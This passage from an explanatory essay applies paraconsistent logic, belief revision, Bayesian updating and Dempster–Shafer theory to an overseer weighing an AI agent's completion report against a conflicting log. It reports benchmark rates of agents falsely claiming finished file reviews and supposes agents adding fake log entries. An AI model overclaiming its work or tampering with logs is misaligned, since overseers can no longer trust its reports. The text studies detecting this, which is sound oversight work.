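A monitor that kept both sentences in a classical belief set would be useless. By explosion, the set would contain every sentence, so the monitor would answer "yes" both when asked whether the agent had deleted the customer database and when asked whether it had left the database alone. If the same set covered many runs, one conflict about file coverage would trigger every alarm for every run. Paraconsistent logics prevent this by rejecting explosion.

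### Evidence for and evidence against

The philosophers Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed the best-known logic for this purpose. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, describe it as a logic for a computer that manages information from several sources, some of them possibly unreliable. For each sentence, the computer records separately whether it has evidence for the sentence and whether it has evidence against it. This gives four values:

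| Value | Evidence for | Evidence against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | Yes | No | "The two defects are real", which rests on the report alone |
| False only | No | Yes | "The agent ran the tests", which the report does not mention and the log counts against |
| Both | Yes | Yes | "The agent read all twelve files" |
| Neither | No | No | "The twelve files are the current versions", which nobody has checked |

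The values describe the evidence, not the facts. A false claim that nobody has compared with a log can be "true only".

"Not" swaps the two kinds of evidence, so it turns "true only" into "false only" and the reverse, and leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged:

| *p* | not *p* |
|---|---|
| True | False |
| Both | Both |
| Neither | Neither |
| False | True |

There is evidence for "*p* and *q*" if there is evidence for each part, and evidence against it if there is evidence against either part:

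| *p* and *q* | *q* True | *q* Both | *q* Neither | *q* False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***p* True** | True | Both | Neither | False |
| ***p* Both** | Both | Both | False | False |
| ***p* Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| ***p* False** | False | False | False | False |

For "or", evidence for either part is enough to support the whole, but evidence against the whole requires evidence against each part:

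| *p* or *q* | *q* True | *q* Both | *q* Neither | *q* False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***p* True** | True | True | True | True |
| ***p* Both** | True | Both | True | Both |
| ***p* Neither** | True | True | Neither | Neither |
| ***p* False** | True | Both | Neither | False |

Combining "both" with "neither" has odd results. "The agent read all twelve files, or the files are the current versions" comes out as "true only", although the records conflict on the first half and nobody has checked the second. The report supports the first half, which is enough to support the whole sentence. Evidence against the sentence would have to count against both halves, and there is none against the second. An overseer who took "true only" to mean "settled" would be misled.

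A conclusion follows from some premises if there is evidence for it whenever there is evidence for every premise. Explosion fails this test because in the twelve-file case there is evidence for *a* and for *¬a*, but none that the agent deleted a database.

### What the overseer can no longer infer

In classical logic, "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" together imply *q*, but in Belnap and Dunn's logic they don't. If *p* is "both" and *q* is "false only", the truth tables give "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" the value "both", so there is evidence for each premise but none for *q*.

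Sometimes the overseer is better off without this inference. Let *p* be "the main agent read file 12" and *q* be "a subagent read file 12". If the report supports *p* and the log counts against it, the only support for "*p* or *q*" may be the disputed claim *p*. It would then be a mistake to combine "*p* or *q*" with the log's evidence against *p* and conclude that a subagent read the file. The classical proof that the agent deleted the customer database relies on the same step.

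But the logic also blocks the inference when nothing is in dispute. Suppose the overseer knows that the agent either deleted a missing file or moved it, and that the agent did not delete it. The overseer still can't conclude that the agent moved the file, because the logic allows that there may also be evidence of deletion.

This also affects the linking assumptions. Classical logic treats *r → a* as "not *r*, or *a*". If a paraconsistent logic keeps that reading, a monitor cannot infer *a* from *r* and *r → a*. Richer logics, such as LET<sub>K</sub><sup>+</sup>, which Borja Macías and colleagues use, add a separate "if … then" that makes this inference valid. In LET<sub>K</sub><sup>+</sup>, the overseer can hold all four original sentences at once. If *r* and *l* are "true only" and *a* is "both", its table for "if … then" gives *r → a* and *l → ¬a* the value "both" (worked out here). The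 conflict therefore appears in the linking assumptions, and what the overseer read in the report and the log remains undisputed.

### Marking a sentence as reliable

LET<sub>K</sub><sup>+</sup> belongs to a family called logics of evidence and truth, which Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues introduced in 2015. These logics add an operator, ∘. The sentence *∘p* means that the information about *p* is reliable, whether it is for *p* or against it. The mark restores two classical rules for *p*:

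- *∘p*, *p* and *¬p* together imply every sentence.
- *∘p* implies "*p* or *¬p*".

The mark also restores the lost inference, so the overseer can infer *q* from "*p* or *q*", *¬p* and *∘p*. For example, an overseer may accept that the agent either deleted or moved the missing file, and that it did not delete it. If the overseer also marks "the agent deleted the missing file" as reliable, the overseer can conclude that the agent moved it.

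With the mark, LET<sub>K</sub><sup>+</sup> has six values, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| Value | Evidence for | Evidence against | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliably false | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The logic excludes the other two combinations, because a reliable sentence can't have evidence both for and against it, or no evidence at all. In the twelve-file case, once the overseer has checked the log for both, "the log has nine read entries" could be reliably true and "the log has an entry for file 12" reliably false.

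Marking the wrong sentence as reliable brings explosion back. Suppose the overseer trusts the log and therefore marks *a* as reliable. They now hold *∘a*, along with *a* from the report and *¬a* from the log, and these three sentences together imply every other sentence. The overseer used the mark to express trust in a source, but it means that the evidence about a sentence does not conflict. To give the log priority over the report, the overseer needs something else, such as an entrenchment ordering.

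Borja Macías and colleagues describe reliability in this sense as unwillingness to change one's opinion. The overseer should therefore give the mark only to sentences that anyone can recheck and that no source disputes. A mark given by mistake can also extend to other sentences, because if *p* is reliably true, LET<sub>K</sub><sup>+</sup> makes "*p* or *q*" reliably true whatever *q* is. The logic also does not tolerate contradictions about the marks themselves, so if a monitor merges the notes of two overseers, one with *∘a* and the other with *¬∘a*, every sentence follows.

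### Why ordinary revision fails in a paraconsistent logic

The overseer also needs a way to take in new evidence. The philosopher Graham Priest has asked why people who tolerate contradictions should ever reject a belief instead of just adding new information to what they already believe. Girard and Tanaka reply that accepting a contradiction is different from resolving one. An overseer who finds a subagent's record of the three missing reads wants to resolve the conflict and drop *¬a*.

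Classical revision has the opposite fault of resolving too much. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP*, consider a reasoner who holds a contradiction on one subject and then learns something about another. Suppose the overseer believes both *a* and *¬a* about coverage, then learns that the reported defects are not real. The Consistency postulate requires the revised beliefs to be consistent, so the overseer would have to settle whether *a* is true without having learned anything about coverage.

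Schwind and his co-authors use Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, which has the values "true", "false" and "both" but not "neither". The AGM postulates can't carry over to LP unchanged. One of them, Vacuity, requires the overseer to give up nothing when new information is compatible with the old beliefs. In LP, all sentences are compatible, because there is a possible situation in which every sentence is "both", so Vacuity would always apply and the overseer would never give anything up.

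A much weaker rule, that learning a tautology changes nothing, doesn't help while the two AGM postulates about conjunctions remain. Those postulates make learning "*p* and *q*" equivalent to learning *p* and then adding *q*, provided that *q* is compatible with the result. In LP it always is. If *p* is a tautology, written ⊤, then:

*K* ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ (⊤ ∧ *q*) = (*K* ∗ ⊤) + *q* = *K* + *q*

Revision is again the same as adding.

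### A price for contradictions

Schwind and colleagues solve this by changing what it means to add a sentence. A situation is representative of some beliefs if they hold in it, but would fail if any "both" in it became plainly true or plainly false. For example, the belief "*p* and *q*" holds in four LP situations. In the first, *p* and *q* are plainly true, and in the other three, at least one of them is "both". Only the first is representative.

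The new form of expansion keeps the representative situations in which the new sentence holds. If there are any, the overseer simply adds the sentence; otherwise the conflict is genuine and the overseer has to revise. With this expansion, the postulates no longer make revision trivial. The operations that satisfy them are provably exactly those that rank all situations by plausibility, with the representative ones ranked as most plausible, and then select the most plausible situations in which the new information holds.

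One such ranking assigns a penalty to each change in a basic sentence's value. Switching a sentence between true and false has a penalty of 1, and changing it from either value to "both" (both true and false) has a penalty *k* that the overseer chooses. Suppose the overseer believes *a* and learns *¬a*. If *k* is below 1, making *a* "both" has the lowest penalty, so the overseer keeps the contradiction. If *k* is 1 or more, the overseer gives up *a*.

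Higher values of *k* matter when accepting one contradiction could save several beliefs. Suppose the overseer believes that the agent read files 10, 11 and 12, then learns that either the agent read none of them or the records for file 12 conflict. The penalty is 3 for giving up all three beliefs and *k* for accepting a contradiction about file 12. The overseer therefore accepts the contradiction if *k* is 2 but gives up the three beliefs if *k* is 4.

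If *k* is below 1, the overseer never gives anything up, as Priest's question suggests. If *k* is 1 or above, a basic sentence stays free of conflict when neither the old beliefs nor the new information conflict on it. Some operations with this property also match any chosen classical revision, provided that the old beliefs are consistent and the overseer writes them in a standard form.

The form of a belief matters because LP distinguishes beliefs that are equivalent in classical logic. Let *s* be "the review is safe to rely on". One overseer believes *a* and *s* separately, and another believes *a* and "not *a*, or *s*". If each overseer learns *¬s*, the first can drop *s* and keep *a* undisputed, but for the second *a* becomes "both". This resembles the case of Abe and Bob, whose identical belief sets did not show that only Bob had inferred one belief from the other. In LP, the two overseers'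 belief sets are different.

### Beliefs that nothing can remove

Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro (2017), in *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change*, build revision around the operator ∘. In their system, AGM∘, an overseer can have seven attitudes to a sentence, some of which overlap:

| Attitude to *p* | What the overseer holds |
|---|---|
| Accepted | *p* |
| Rejected | *¬p* |
| Undetermined | Neither *p* nor *¬p* |
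| Overdetermined | Both *p* and *¬p* |
| Consistent | *∘p* |
| Boldly accepted | *p* and *∘p* |
| Boldly rejected | *¬p* and *∘p* |

The mark makes a belief impossible to remove: if *K* contains *∘p*, then *K* ÷ *p* = *K*. This resembles shielding a belief from revision, but contrary evidence does more damage. An overseer who shielded *l → ¬a* had to dismiss a genuine subagent's record, whereas in AGM∘ the Success postulate still requires the overseer to accept new information. In versions of the system where marking a sentence also marks its negation, an overseer who boldly rejects *a* and then learns *a* can't remove *¬a*, adds *a* anyway, and ends up believing everything. The overseer can avoid this by withdrawing the mark first, but some of the logics that AGM∘ covers also protect the marks from removal.

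AGM∘ is more helpful for a conflict that the overseer has not marked as settled. External revision, (*K* + *p*) ÷ *¬p*, adds *p* first and then removes *¬p*. Between the two steps the overseer holds both, and can stay there while looking for subagents' records. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed external revision for belief bases, because a classical belief set that contained both would contain every sentence. Testa and colleagues extend it to belief sets by using a negation for which a contradiction does not entail everything.

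They do the same for consolidation and semi-revision. But consolidation can't undo an explosion. If *K* already contains every sentence, *K*! is the same set.

The system does not specify which side of a conflict to remove, and the mark has no degrees. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) discusses entrenchment in logics of this kind. Schwind and colleagues also point out that the main theorems for AGM∘ cover only the basic postulates, while their own theorems also cover the two postulates about conjunctions.

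### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

Borja Macías and colleagues combine the six values with probability. For any sentence *p*, each value has a probability, and the six add up to 1. The probability of *p* is the total for the three values that include evidence for it, and the probability of *¬p* is the total for the three that include evidence against it. "Both" counts towards each total and "neither" towards neither. If *c* is the probability of "both" and *u* is the probability of "neither", it follows that:

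P(*p*) + P(*¬p*) = 1 + *c* − *u*

P(*p*) is therefore the probability that there is evidence for *p*, which is different from the probability that *p* is true.

This is useful when the overseer is unsure what the evidence is. An agent might report, as Gemini did, that it had "cross-checked" the files. If there is a 90% chance that the phrase claims a complete reading, so that *a* is "both", and a 10% chance that it doesn't, so that *a* is "false only", then P(*a*) is 0.9 and P(*¬a*) is 1, which add up to 1.9.

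To work out what this implies for other sentences, the overseer can use Jeffrey updating, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. The overseer assigns a new probability, λ<sub>*v*</sub>, to each value *v* of *p*. The probability of any other sentence *q*, given each of those values, stays the same:

P<sub>new</sub>(*q*) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> λ<sub>*v*</sub> × P(*q* | *p* has value *v*)

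Suppose also that in past reviews the agent missed a defect 60% of the time when *a* was "both" and 70% of the time when *a* was "false only". The new probability of a missed defect is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.61.

Under this rule, a value that starts with probability 0 must stay at 0, and updating on two different sentences can give different results depending on the order. A more serious limit for an overseer is that the calculation doesn't estimate whether the agent read all twelve files. The 90% is the chance that the records conflict, and the method doesn't divide it between a true report and a false one.

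### A judge that tries to verify and to refute

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 method by the same researchers, in which a language model assigns the values by judging each claim twice. The model answers one prompt about whether it can verify the claim and another about whether it can refute it, and each pair of answers corresponds to one of the four values. The method takes a majority vote over repeated answers and stores the result, so that a claim keeps the same value throughout a chain of reasoning. The reasoning uses analytic containment, a different paraconsistent logic from Belnap and Dunn's.

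The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half of them difficult science questions and half short factual ones. The judge abstained when it could both verify and refute an answer, and when it could do neither. On the remaining answers, it scored about 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a judge that had to choose "true" or "false" for every answer. But it gave a verdict on only about 54% of the answers and used roughly twice as much text. Since the simpler judge could not skip hard questions, the comparison does not show that this method chooses what to skip better than another rule would.

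About 30% of the answers came out as "both", but the rate depended heavily on the model. In one breakdown of the factual questions, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the answers and almost always did at least one. The Claude models did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. An overseer who used such a judge would therefore have to determine whether a "both" came from conflicting records or from the judge's tendency to return that verdict. These models were answering from memory, and the study did not test the method on agents' reports and logs.

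Allen and colleagues also show that a reasoner can keep working despite many contradictions. They gave their reasoner 228 statements about medicines, from which it inferred another 712. It found 92 contradictions, including one involving an inference that opioids are not addictive, but did not go on to derive every other statement. A classical reasoner that accepted both sides of even one contradiction could have proved any statement about any medicine.

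### Whether classical belief bases are enough

A defender of classical logic can reply that an overseer doesn't need a paraconsistent logic. A belief base can contain *a* and *¬a* as long as nobody draws all its consequences, and the overseer can consolidate it later. In the meantime, the overseer can still answer some questions. If *d* is "the two defects are real", the largest consistent parts of the base {*a*, *¬a*, *d*} are {*a*, *d*} and {*¬a*, *d*}. Both contain *d*, so the overseer can rely on *d* however the conflict ends. Within each part, all classical inferences remain valid, including the one from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" to *q*.

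This reply is strong for a single review with one conflict. A base can also preserve information that the four values lose. If the overseer stores *r*, *r → a*, *l* and *l → ¬a*, they can trace the support for *a* to the report. The value "both" records only that there is evidence on each side.

However, the result depends on how the overseer divides the report. If the overseer stores "the agent read all twelve files and the two defects are real" as one sentence, the largest consistent parts are {*a* ∧ *d*} and {*¬a*}. The second doesn't imply *d*, so the overseer can no longer conclude that the defects are real. In Belnap and Dunn's logic, *a* would be "both" and *d* would still be "true only". Consolidation can also erase the difference between a disputed claim and an unchecked one. If the overseer has no preference and drops both *a* and *¬a*, the new base contains nothing about whether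 the agent read all the files, and only a saved copy of the old base would show the conflict.

If a belief base contained 92 independent contradictions and each could be resolved either way, it would have 2<sup>92</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, consistent versions. A program would have to find the conflicts relevant to a question before it could answer safely, though it would not have to list every version. A paraconsistent reasoner can leave the disputed sentences marked "both" and continue. Paraconsistent logic is more useful for an automated monitor that has to keep answering questions while conflicts from many runs remain unresolved. A developer with one disputed review probably needs only a belief base with a separate entry for each claim.

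### When the overseer has to act

The developer eventually has to decide whether to rely on the review, and the value "both" doesn't settle that. Allen and colleagues defend abstaining when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and give the example of medical diagnosis, where a program can leave an ambiguous case to human judgment. An automated monitor can do the same, but the developer may have nobody else to ask.

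The values can still help the developer choose the next step, which is to find out which record is wrong if the claim is marked "both", or to collect evidence if it is marked "neither". These steps take time, so an overseer who leaves a claim at "both" should decide in advance what evidence would settle it and how long to wait.

Leaving the claim at "both" indefinitely would favor an agent that overclaims, because its false reports would never count against it. It would also treat the two sources as equally reliable when the overseer may have evidence that they aren't. For example, an overseer of a long file review who keeps *a* at "both" is ignoring how often claims of a complete review were false on OverclaimBench. If the decision can't wait, such as when someone has to approve a payment, the overseer has to judge how likely each account is to be true.

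## Weighing the report against the log with probabilities

With probabilities, an overseer can judge how likely the agent is to have done the work, even while the report and the log disagree. Instead of keeping or dropping the linking assumptions *r → a* and *l → ¬a*, the overseer assigns each source two rates: how often it would produce this message if the work was complete, and how often it would if the work was not.

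### The odds that a review was complete

Suppose an agent is assigned a long file review. Let *a* mean that it opened every file, *r* that it reported a complete review, and *l* that the log has a gap. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds on *a* are the prior odds multiplied by the joint likelihood ratio of the report and the log, P(*r*, *l* | *a*) / P(*r*, *l* | *¬a*). By the definition of conditional probability, the numerator equals P(*r* | *a*) × P(*l* | *a*, *r*), and the denominator factors the same way with *¬a* in place of *a*.

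Now suppose the messages are independent given the facts. Among complete reviews, the log is then no more likely to show a gap when the agent claims completeness than when it doesn't, and the same is true among incomplete reviews. P(*l* | *a*, *r*) is then just P(*l* | *a*), and the ratio splits in two:

P(*a* | *r*, *l*) / P(*¬a* | *r*, *l*) = [P(*a*) / P(*¬a*)] × [P(*r* | *a*) / P(*r* | *¬a*)] × [P(*l* | *a*) / P(*l* | *¬a*)]

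In OverclaimBench's pooled results, 32.1% of runs were complete, and models reported 52.8% of the incomplete runs as complete. Smyth and colleagues judged completeness from their own combined records, and this example treats those judgments as correct. It also assumes that models report 95% of complete runs as complete, and that the overseer's log shows a gap in 98% of incomplete runs and wrongly shows one in 2% of complete runs. The last row raises that 2% to 20%, as might happen if the log left out subagents' reads.

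| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on *a* | Probability of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.47 | 32% |
| Report claims completeness | 0.95 / 0.528 = 1.80 | 0.85 | 46% |
| Log also shows a gap (wrong-gap rate 2%) | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.020 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| Log also shows a gap (wrong-gap rate 20%) | 0.20 / 0.98 = 0.204 | 0.17 | 15% |

Complete runs make the claim more often than incomplete ones, so the claim raises the probability that the review was complete, even though more than half of such claims are false. It would lower that probability only if complete runs made the claim less than 52.8% of the time.

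Missing subagent records mostly affect what the overseer can conclude from a gap in the log. If the log shows no gap, the probability that the review was complete is 98% with the better log and 97% with the worse one. A log that omits some file reads is therefore poor evidence that an agent skipped files, but it can still confirm a claim that the review was complete.

The result depends heavily on the agent and the task. Grok-4.6 completed 18 of its 100 reviews and falsely claimed to have completed another 8. Qwen3.8-27B completed 43 and falsely claimed to have completed another 42. If both agents claim completeness in 95% of the reviews they do complete, such a claim is true 68% of the time from Grok and 49% of the time from Qwen. Grok's claims are therefore more credible even though it completed fewer reviews, but 8 false claims are too few to estimate its rate of false claims precisely.

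For a short job, an overseer might assume that 90% of reviews are complete. Suppose the model claims its review is complete but the log shows a gap. With the other rates unchanged, the probability that the review is complete is 25% if the log wrongly shows a gap in 2% of complete reviews, and 77% if it does so in 20%. The same claim and log that should make the overseer doubt a long review could therefore leave a short one probably complete.

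### When the sources depend on each other

Multiplying the two ratios is wrong if one source influences the other or if something else influences both.

**Reports written from the log.** Suppose an agent finds nine reads in the log and copies that number into its report. The report then adds no evidence. With the 20% wrong-gap rate, the probability of a complete review is 8.8% based on the log alone. An overseer who also counted the report's lack of a completeness claim as independent evidence would get 1.0%. If the log had missed a subagent, the report would miss it too, and the two would seem to confirm each other.

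An agent that overclaims might also add fake reads to the log if it can edit it. If it does so in 10% of the incomplete runs it claims are complete, a log without a gap gives an 88% probability that the run was complete, down from 98% with the better log. A log with a gap still gives about 2%, because an agent has no obvious reason to delete evidence of its own work. Tampering therefore mainly makes agreement between the report and the log less reliable as evidence, while missing records mainly affect contradictions.

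A checker that sees the agent's claim before it looks at the log may interpret the log in the claim's favor. In the extreme case, it approves everything, and its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test whether seeing the claim caused their checker's leniency, but they did hand-code its decisions. If the error rates they found among approvals and among rejections hold generally, an approval's likelihood ratio lies between 1 and 2.9, however often the checker approves (calculated here). OverclaimBench uses a safer design, in which a program counts the files before anything reads the report.

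**Hidden differences between runs.** The 20% rate could also be an average of two very different situations. Suppose a fifth of complete runs use subagents whose reads never reach the main log, and the log is otherwise accurate. If the agent delegated the reading, the log will have a gap whether or not the review was complete, so the overseer should stay at 46%. If it didn't, a gap makes it almost certain that the review was incomplete. The table's 15% is wrong in both cases. The overseer can usually tell which case applies because the call that starts a subagent appears in the main log.

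The overclaiming rate may also depend on whether the agent delegated work. Among incomplete reviews by Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, 55.8% of the runs that used subagents overclaimed, compared with 74.1% of those that didn't. The agents chose when to delegate, so subagents may not have caused the difference, but an overseer who knows whether the agent delegated should use the rate for that case.

### Sources of unknown reliability

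So far we have assumed that the overseer knows each source's error rates in advance. Philosophers have also modeled cases where the overseer is unsure how reliable a source is and uses its message to judge both the claim and the source's reliability.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose output has nothing to do with the facts. Let *h* be the prior probability of a claim, *w* the probability that the source is reliable, and *g* the probability that a randomizer would make the claim. If *h* and *w* are independent, then once the source has made the claim:

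P(claim is true) = *h*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*g*] / [*hw* + (1 − *w*)*g*]

P(source is reliable) = *hw* / [*hw* + (1 − *w*)*g*]

If *h* is 0.321, the figure from OverclaimBench, and *w* and *g* are both assumed to be 0.5, then the agent's claim of a complete review raises the probability that the review was complete from 32% to 59% and lowers the probability that the agent is reliable from 50% to 39%. Trust in the agent falls whenever *h* is below *g*, meaning that a randomizer was more likely to make the claim than the claim was to be true. If *g* is 0.9 instead, the probability that the review was complete rises only to 50%, and the probability that the agent is reliable falls to 26%.

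The overseer can treat the log as a second source. Assume that the log has a 90% chance of being reliable and that an unreliable log would show a gap half the time. A single calculation then gives the overseer revised probabilities for the work, the agent and the log. After the contradiction, the review has a 7% chance of being complete, the agent's chance of being reliable falls from 50% to 5%, and the log's falls from 90% to 88% (all calculated here). The agent's chance falls so far because the calculation assumes that a reliable source never makes a mistake.

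An overseer in doubt might ask the agent to confirm its claim. Bovens and Hartmann compare a second positive report from the same source with one from an independent source that has the same *w* and *g*. Either report raises the probability of the claim, but the one from the same source raises it more only if (1 − *g*)(1 − *w*) is above one half. In that case a source that guessed would seldom make the claim twice, so repetition is good evidence that it isn't guessing. If an unreliable agent would claim completeness at least half the time, the condition cannot hold, and the overseer should find another source.

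A second positive report can lower an overseer's confidence in a hypothesis, even if it covers a different point from the first. Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent worked carefully, and the agent reports that the configuration is sound and then that the tests pass. Bovens and Hartmann show that confidence can fall if the agent was unlikely to be reliable, would probably have given good news anyway, and was reporting on points that are only weak evidence for the hypothesis. In that case, the two reports mostly suggest that the agent approves everything.

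They also analyze calibration, which means testing an instrument on cases with known answers. Their example is a dating technique tried on artifacts with dates carved into them. An overseer could calibrate a log by running a script that reads twelve known files, some through subagents, and counting how many reads the log records. The overseer could then use a measured wrong-gap rate instead of an assumed one.

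Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, describes Laputa, a program that simulates people who exchange claims and update their beliefs and their trust together. Trust in Laputa is a probability distribution over *x*, the chance that a source tells the truth, from 0 for a source that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. If *M* is the mean of that distribution, a claim with prior probability *h* gets the new probability

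*Mh* / [*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*)]

The overseer then multiplies the weight on each value of *x* by the probability of the claim given that value, *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. When *M* is below one half, a claim counts as evidence for its opposite. In one simulated step, Sherlock Holmes hears "not *p*" from his brother Mycroft, whom he trusts at 0.189, and his belief in *p* rises from 0.52 to 0.82.

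An overseer should rarely treat an agent's claim as evidence that the opposite is true. An agent that always says its work is complete makes many false claims, but it is equally likely to say so whether or not it did the work, so the overseer should ignore the claim.

### Where the models disagree

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Bovens and Hartmann's approach with Olsson's. The two differ first in their worst kind of source, which answers at random in Bovens and Hartmann's approach and consistently lies in Olsson's.

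The two models also differ in how they handle mixed messages. Suppose an agent says that it read all twelve files, then that it didn't, then that it did. In Bovens and Hartmann's model a reliable source never contradicts itself, so the agent must be a randomizer, and the overseer goes back to the prior probability. In Olsson's model the same answers are compatible with many degrees of reliability, so the overseer can still learn something from them.

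The third disagreement is about whether the order of reports matters. Bovens and Hartmann put all reports from a source into one calculation, so order has no effect. Olsson updates after each report and treats belief and trust as independent at every step, even though the previous report has already linked them. For example, take the prior of 32.1% and an initial trust distribution with a mean of two thirds, which Merdes and colleagues use in their main simulations. If the agent claims completeness and then denies it, step-by-step updating gives a 36.5% probability of completeness. The reverse order gives 35.8%. A single calculation gives 32.1%, the same as the prior, because a claim and a denial from the same source cancel out (all calculated here).

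Merdes and colleagues then simulated both models with sources of every level of accuracy. Each simulated person received ten reports and updated after each one. Those who adjusted their trust in the source ended up hardly more accurate than those who kept it fixed at 0.66, and neither group detected a source that was consistently wrong. Someone who starts out mildly trusting and hears the same falsehood ten times comes to believe it, and then trusts the source more for repeating it. Knowing how often such claims are true helped Olsson's model with some misleading sources, but when that rate was very high or very low, both models nearly ignored the reports.

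The authors conclude that neither model can establish a source's reliability without a record of whether its past claims were true. An overseer who has only the report and their own expectations lacks such a record, but can build one by checking earlier reports against good logs.

Both models also assume that a source's reliability is independent of whether its claim is true. Merdes and colleagues defend this for ordinary claims, since whether vaccines cause autism doesn't affect the person who says they do. They allow exceptions for claims about human psychology, because these may also be true of the person making them. An agent's report on its own work is probably another exception, because a long and tedious task could make an agent both skip files and misdescribe what it did.

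### Setting part of the evidence aside

In belief-function theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, the overseer divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among *a*, *¬a* and "either" for each source's message. Mass on "either" represents ignorance, because the source does not settle the question. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (Zhou, Martin and Pan, 2018) gives the standard way to discount a source with reliability α. The overseer multiplies every mass by α and adds the remaining 1 − α to "either". A completely unreliable source therefore leaves the overseer ignorant, and its claim does not count as evidence for the opposite.

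Assume a reliability of 0.5 for the report and 0.9 for the log. The report then puts 0.5 on *a*, the log puts 0.9 on *¬a*, and the rest goes to "either". To combine two independent sources, the overseer multiplies their masses and assigns each product to whatever both messages allow:

| | Log: *¬a* (0.9) | Log: either (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Report: *a* (0.5)** | Conflict: 0.45 | *a*: 0.05 |
| **Report: either (0.5)** | *¬a*: 0.45 | Either: 0.05 |

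Dempster's rule discards the 0.45 of the mass assigned to both *a* and *¬a*, because they can't both be true, and divides the rest by 0.55. That leaves 0.09 on *a*, 0.82 on *¬a* and 0.09 on "either", so support for a complete review lies between 9% and 18%. Splitting the "either" mass equally gives 14%, the same as Bovens and Hartmann's model with even prior odds and randomizers that guess at 50% (calculated here).

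Other rules, by Yager and by Dubois and Prade, count the conflict as added uncertainty. With only two possibilities, both rules move the 0.45 to "either", and the range becomes 5% to 55%. Dempster's rule suits an overseer who is confident in the two reliability figures. The wider range is better if the contradiction itself suggests that those figures were wrong. If the overseer trusts both sources completely, all the mass is in conflict and Dempster's rule gives no answer.

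Philippe Smets proposed a version of Dempster's rule that keeps the conflict, and argued that the conflict can serve as an alarm. Zhou and colleagues explain that this alarm is imperfect because part of the conflict can come from uncertainty within each source. For example, combining two checkers that each put 0.5 on *a* and 0.5 on *¬a* produces a conflict of 0.5, although the checkers agree exactly. With many sources, the conflict can approach 1 even when most of them agree.

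Some methods estimate how reliable a source is from how much it disagrees with the others, and discount it accordingly. With only a report and a log, each disagrees equally with the other, so the overseer can't learn from these methods which is wrong. Zhou and colleagues assume that at least half of the sources are reliable, and their rule gives more weight to what the sources have in common. If an overseer entered the agent's plan, progress messages and report as three separate sources, the agent's account would outweigh the log because three of the four sources would come from the agent.

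### How people weigh conflicting sources

People consider a source's trustworthiness when statements conflict. *Latest results* (2013), a news page, describes an experiment that Ann Wolf, Susann Rieger and Markus Knauff published in 2012. Participants read two statements from people with different occupations, such as "If Chris goes to work then he will take the car" and "Chris does not take the car". They then learned as a fact that Chris went to work, which made the three statements inconsistent, and chose which of the first two they believed more. They believed the "if … then" statement significantly less when it came from someone in a less trusted occupation, such as a used-car salesman, than when it came from someone like a pilot or firefighter.

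The arrangement also mattered, as participants believed the "if … then" statement less when the fact was that Chris did not take the car and the other speaker had said that he went to work. An overseer who believes *r* and *r → a*, then accepts *¬a* from the log as fact, faces a problem of this form. The result suggests that the overseer would be relatively willing to doubt that the agent's reports are true. But the experimenters guaranteed that their fact was true, and an overseer has no such guarantee for the log.

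People also seem to judge sources by their claims. Merdes and colleagues report that *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people update their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together, at least in simple scenarios. It also found tentative evidence that people sometimes take a claim as evidence for its opposite. Judging sources by their claims could make overseers less likely to catch a false report that sounds ordinary. If they expect agents to finish their work, a claim of completeness will raise their trust, whether or not it is true.

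Checking a trace takes attention, which fades as the work goes on. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize a small study by Catalan and colleagues, in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. They also cite a study of people supervising agents that operate computers, in which the method of supervision affected whether people saw problematic actions more than whether they could correct them.

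An overseer needs a likelihood ratio for a human reviewer's "looks fine", as for any other message. The ratio is how often the reviewer approves accurate reports divided by how often they approve inaccurate ones. The reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute, since the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

### What numbers add to rankings

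An overseer can compare sources by rank, without probabilities. *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (Ebrahimi, 2017) proposes a system in which each input pairs a claim with its source, and the overseer ranks the reliability of inputs on the same scale as the entrenchment of beliefs. The overseer gives up a belief only if the input against it ranks higher. If *a* has rank 2, the overseer gives it up when the log has rank 3 on missing reads, but not when the log has rank 2. Ebrahimi leaves it to other fields to explain where these ranks come from.

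Using probabilities lets an overseer account for the base rate, which a ranking of the two sources leaves out. An overseer who ranks the log above the report will side with the log in every contradiction. With the 20% wrong-gap rate, that is right for the long review, which has a 15% probability of being complete, but wrong for the short one, which has a 77% probability. Probabilities also let several weak but independent pieces of evidence outweigh a strong one, which the weakest-premise rule does not allow.

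These advantages depend on rates that an overseer often has to guess. For the long review, the table shows how different guesses change the probability that the review is complete, given a report of completeness and a gap in the log.

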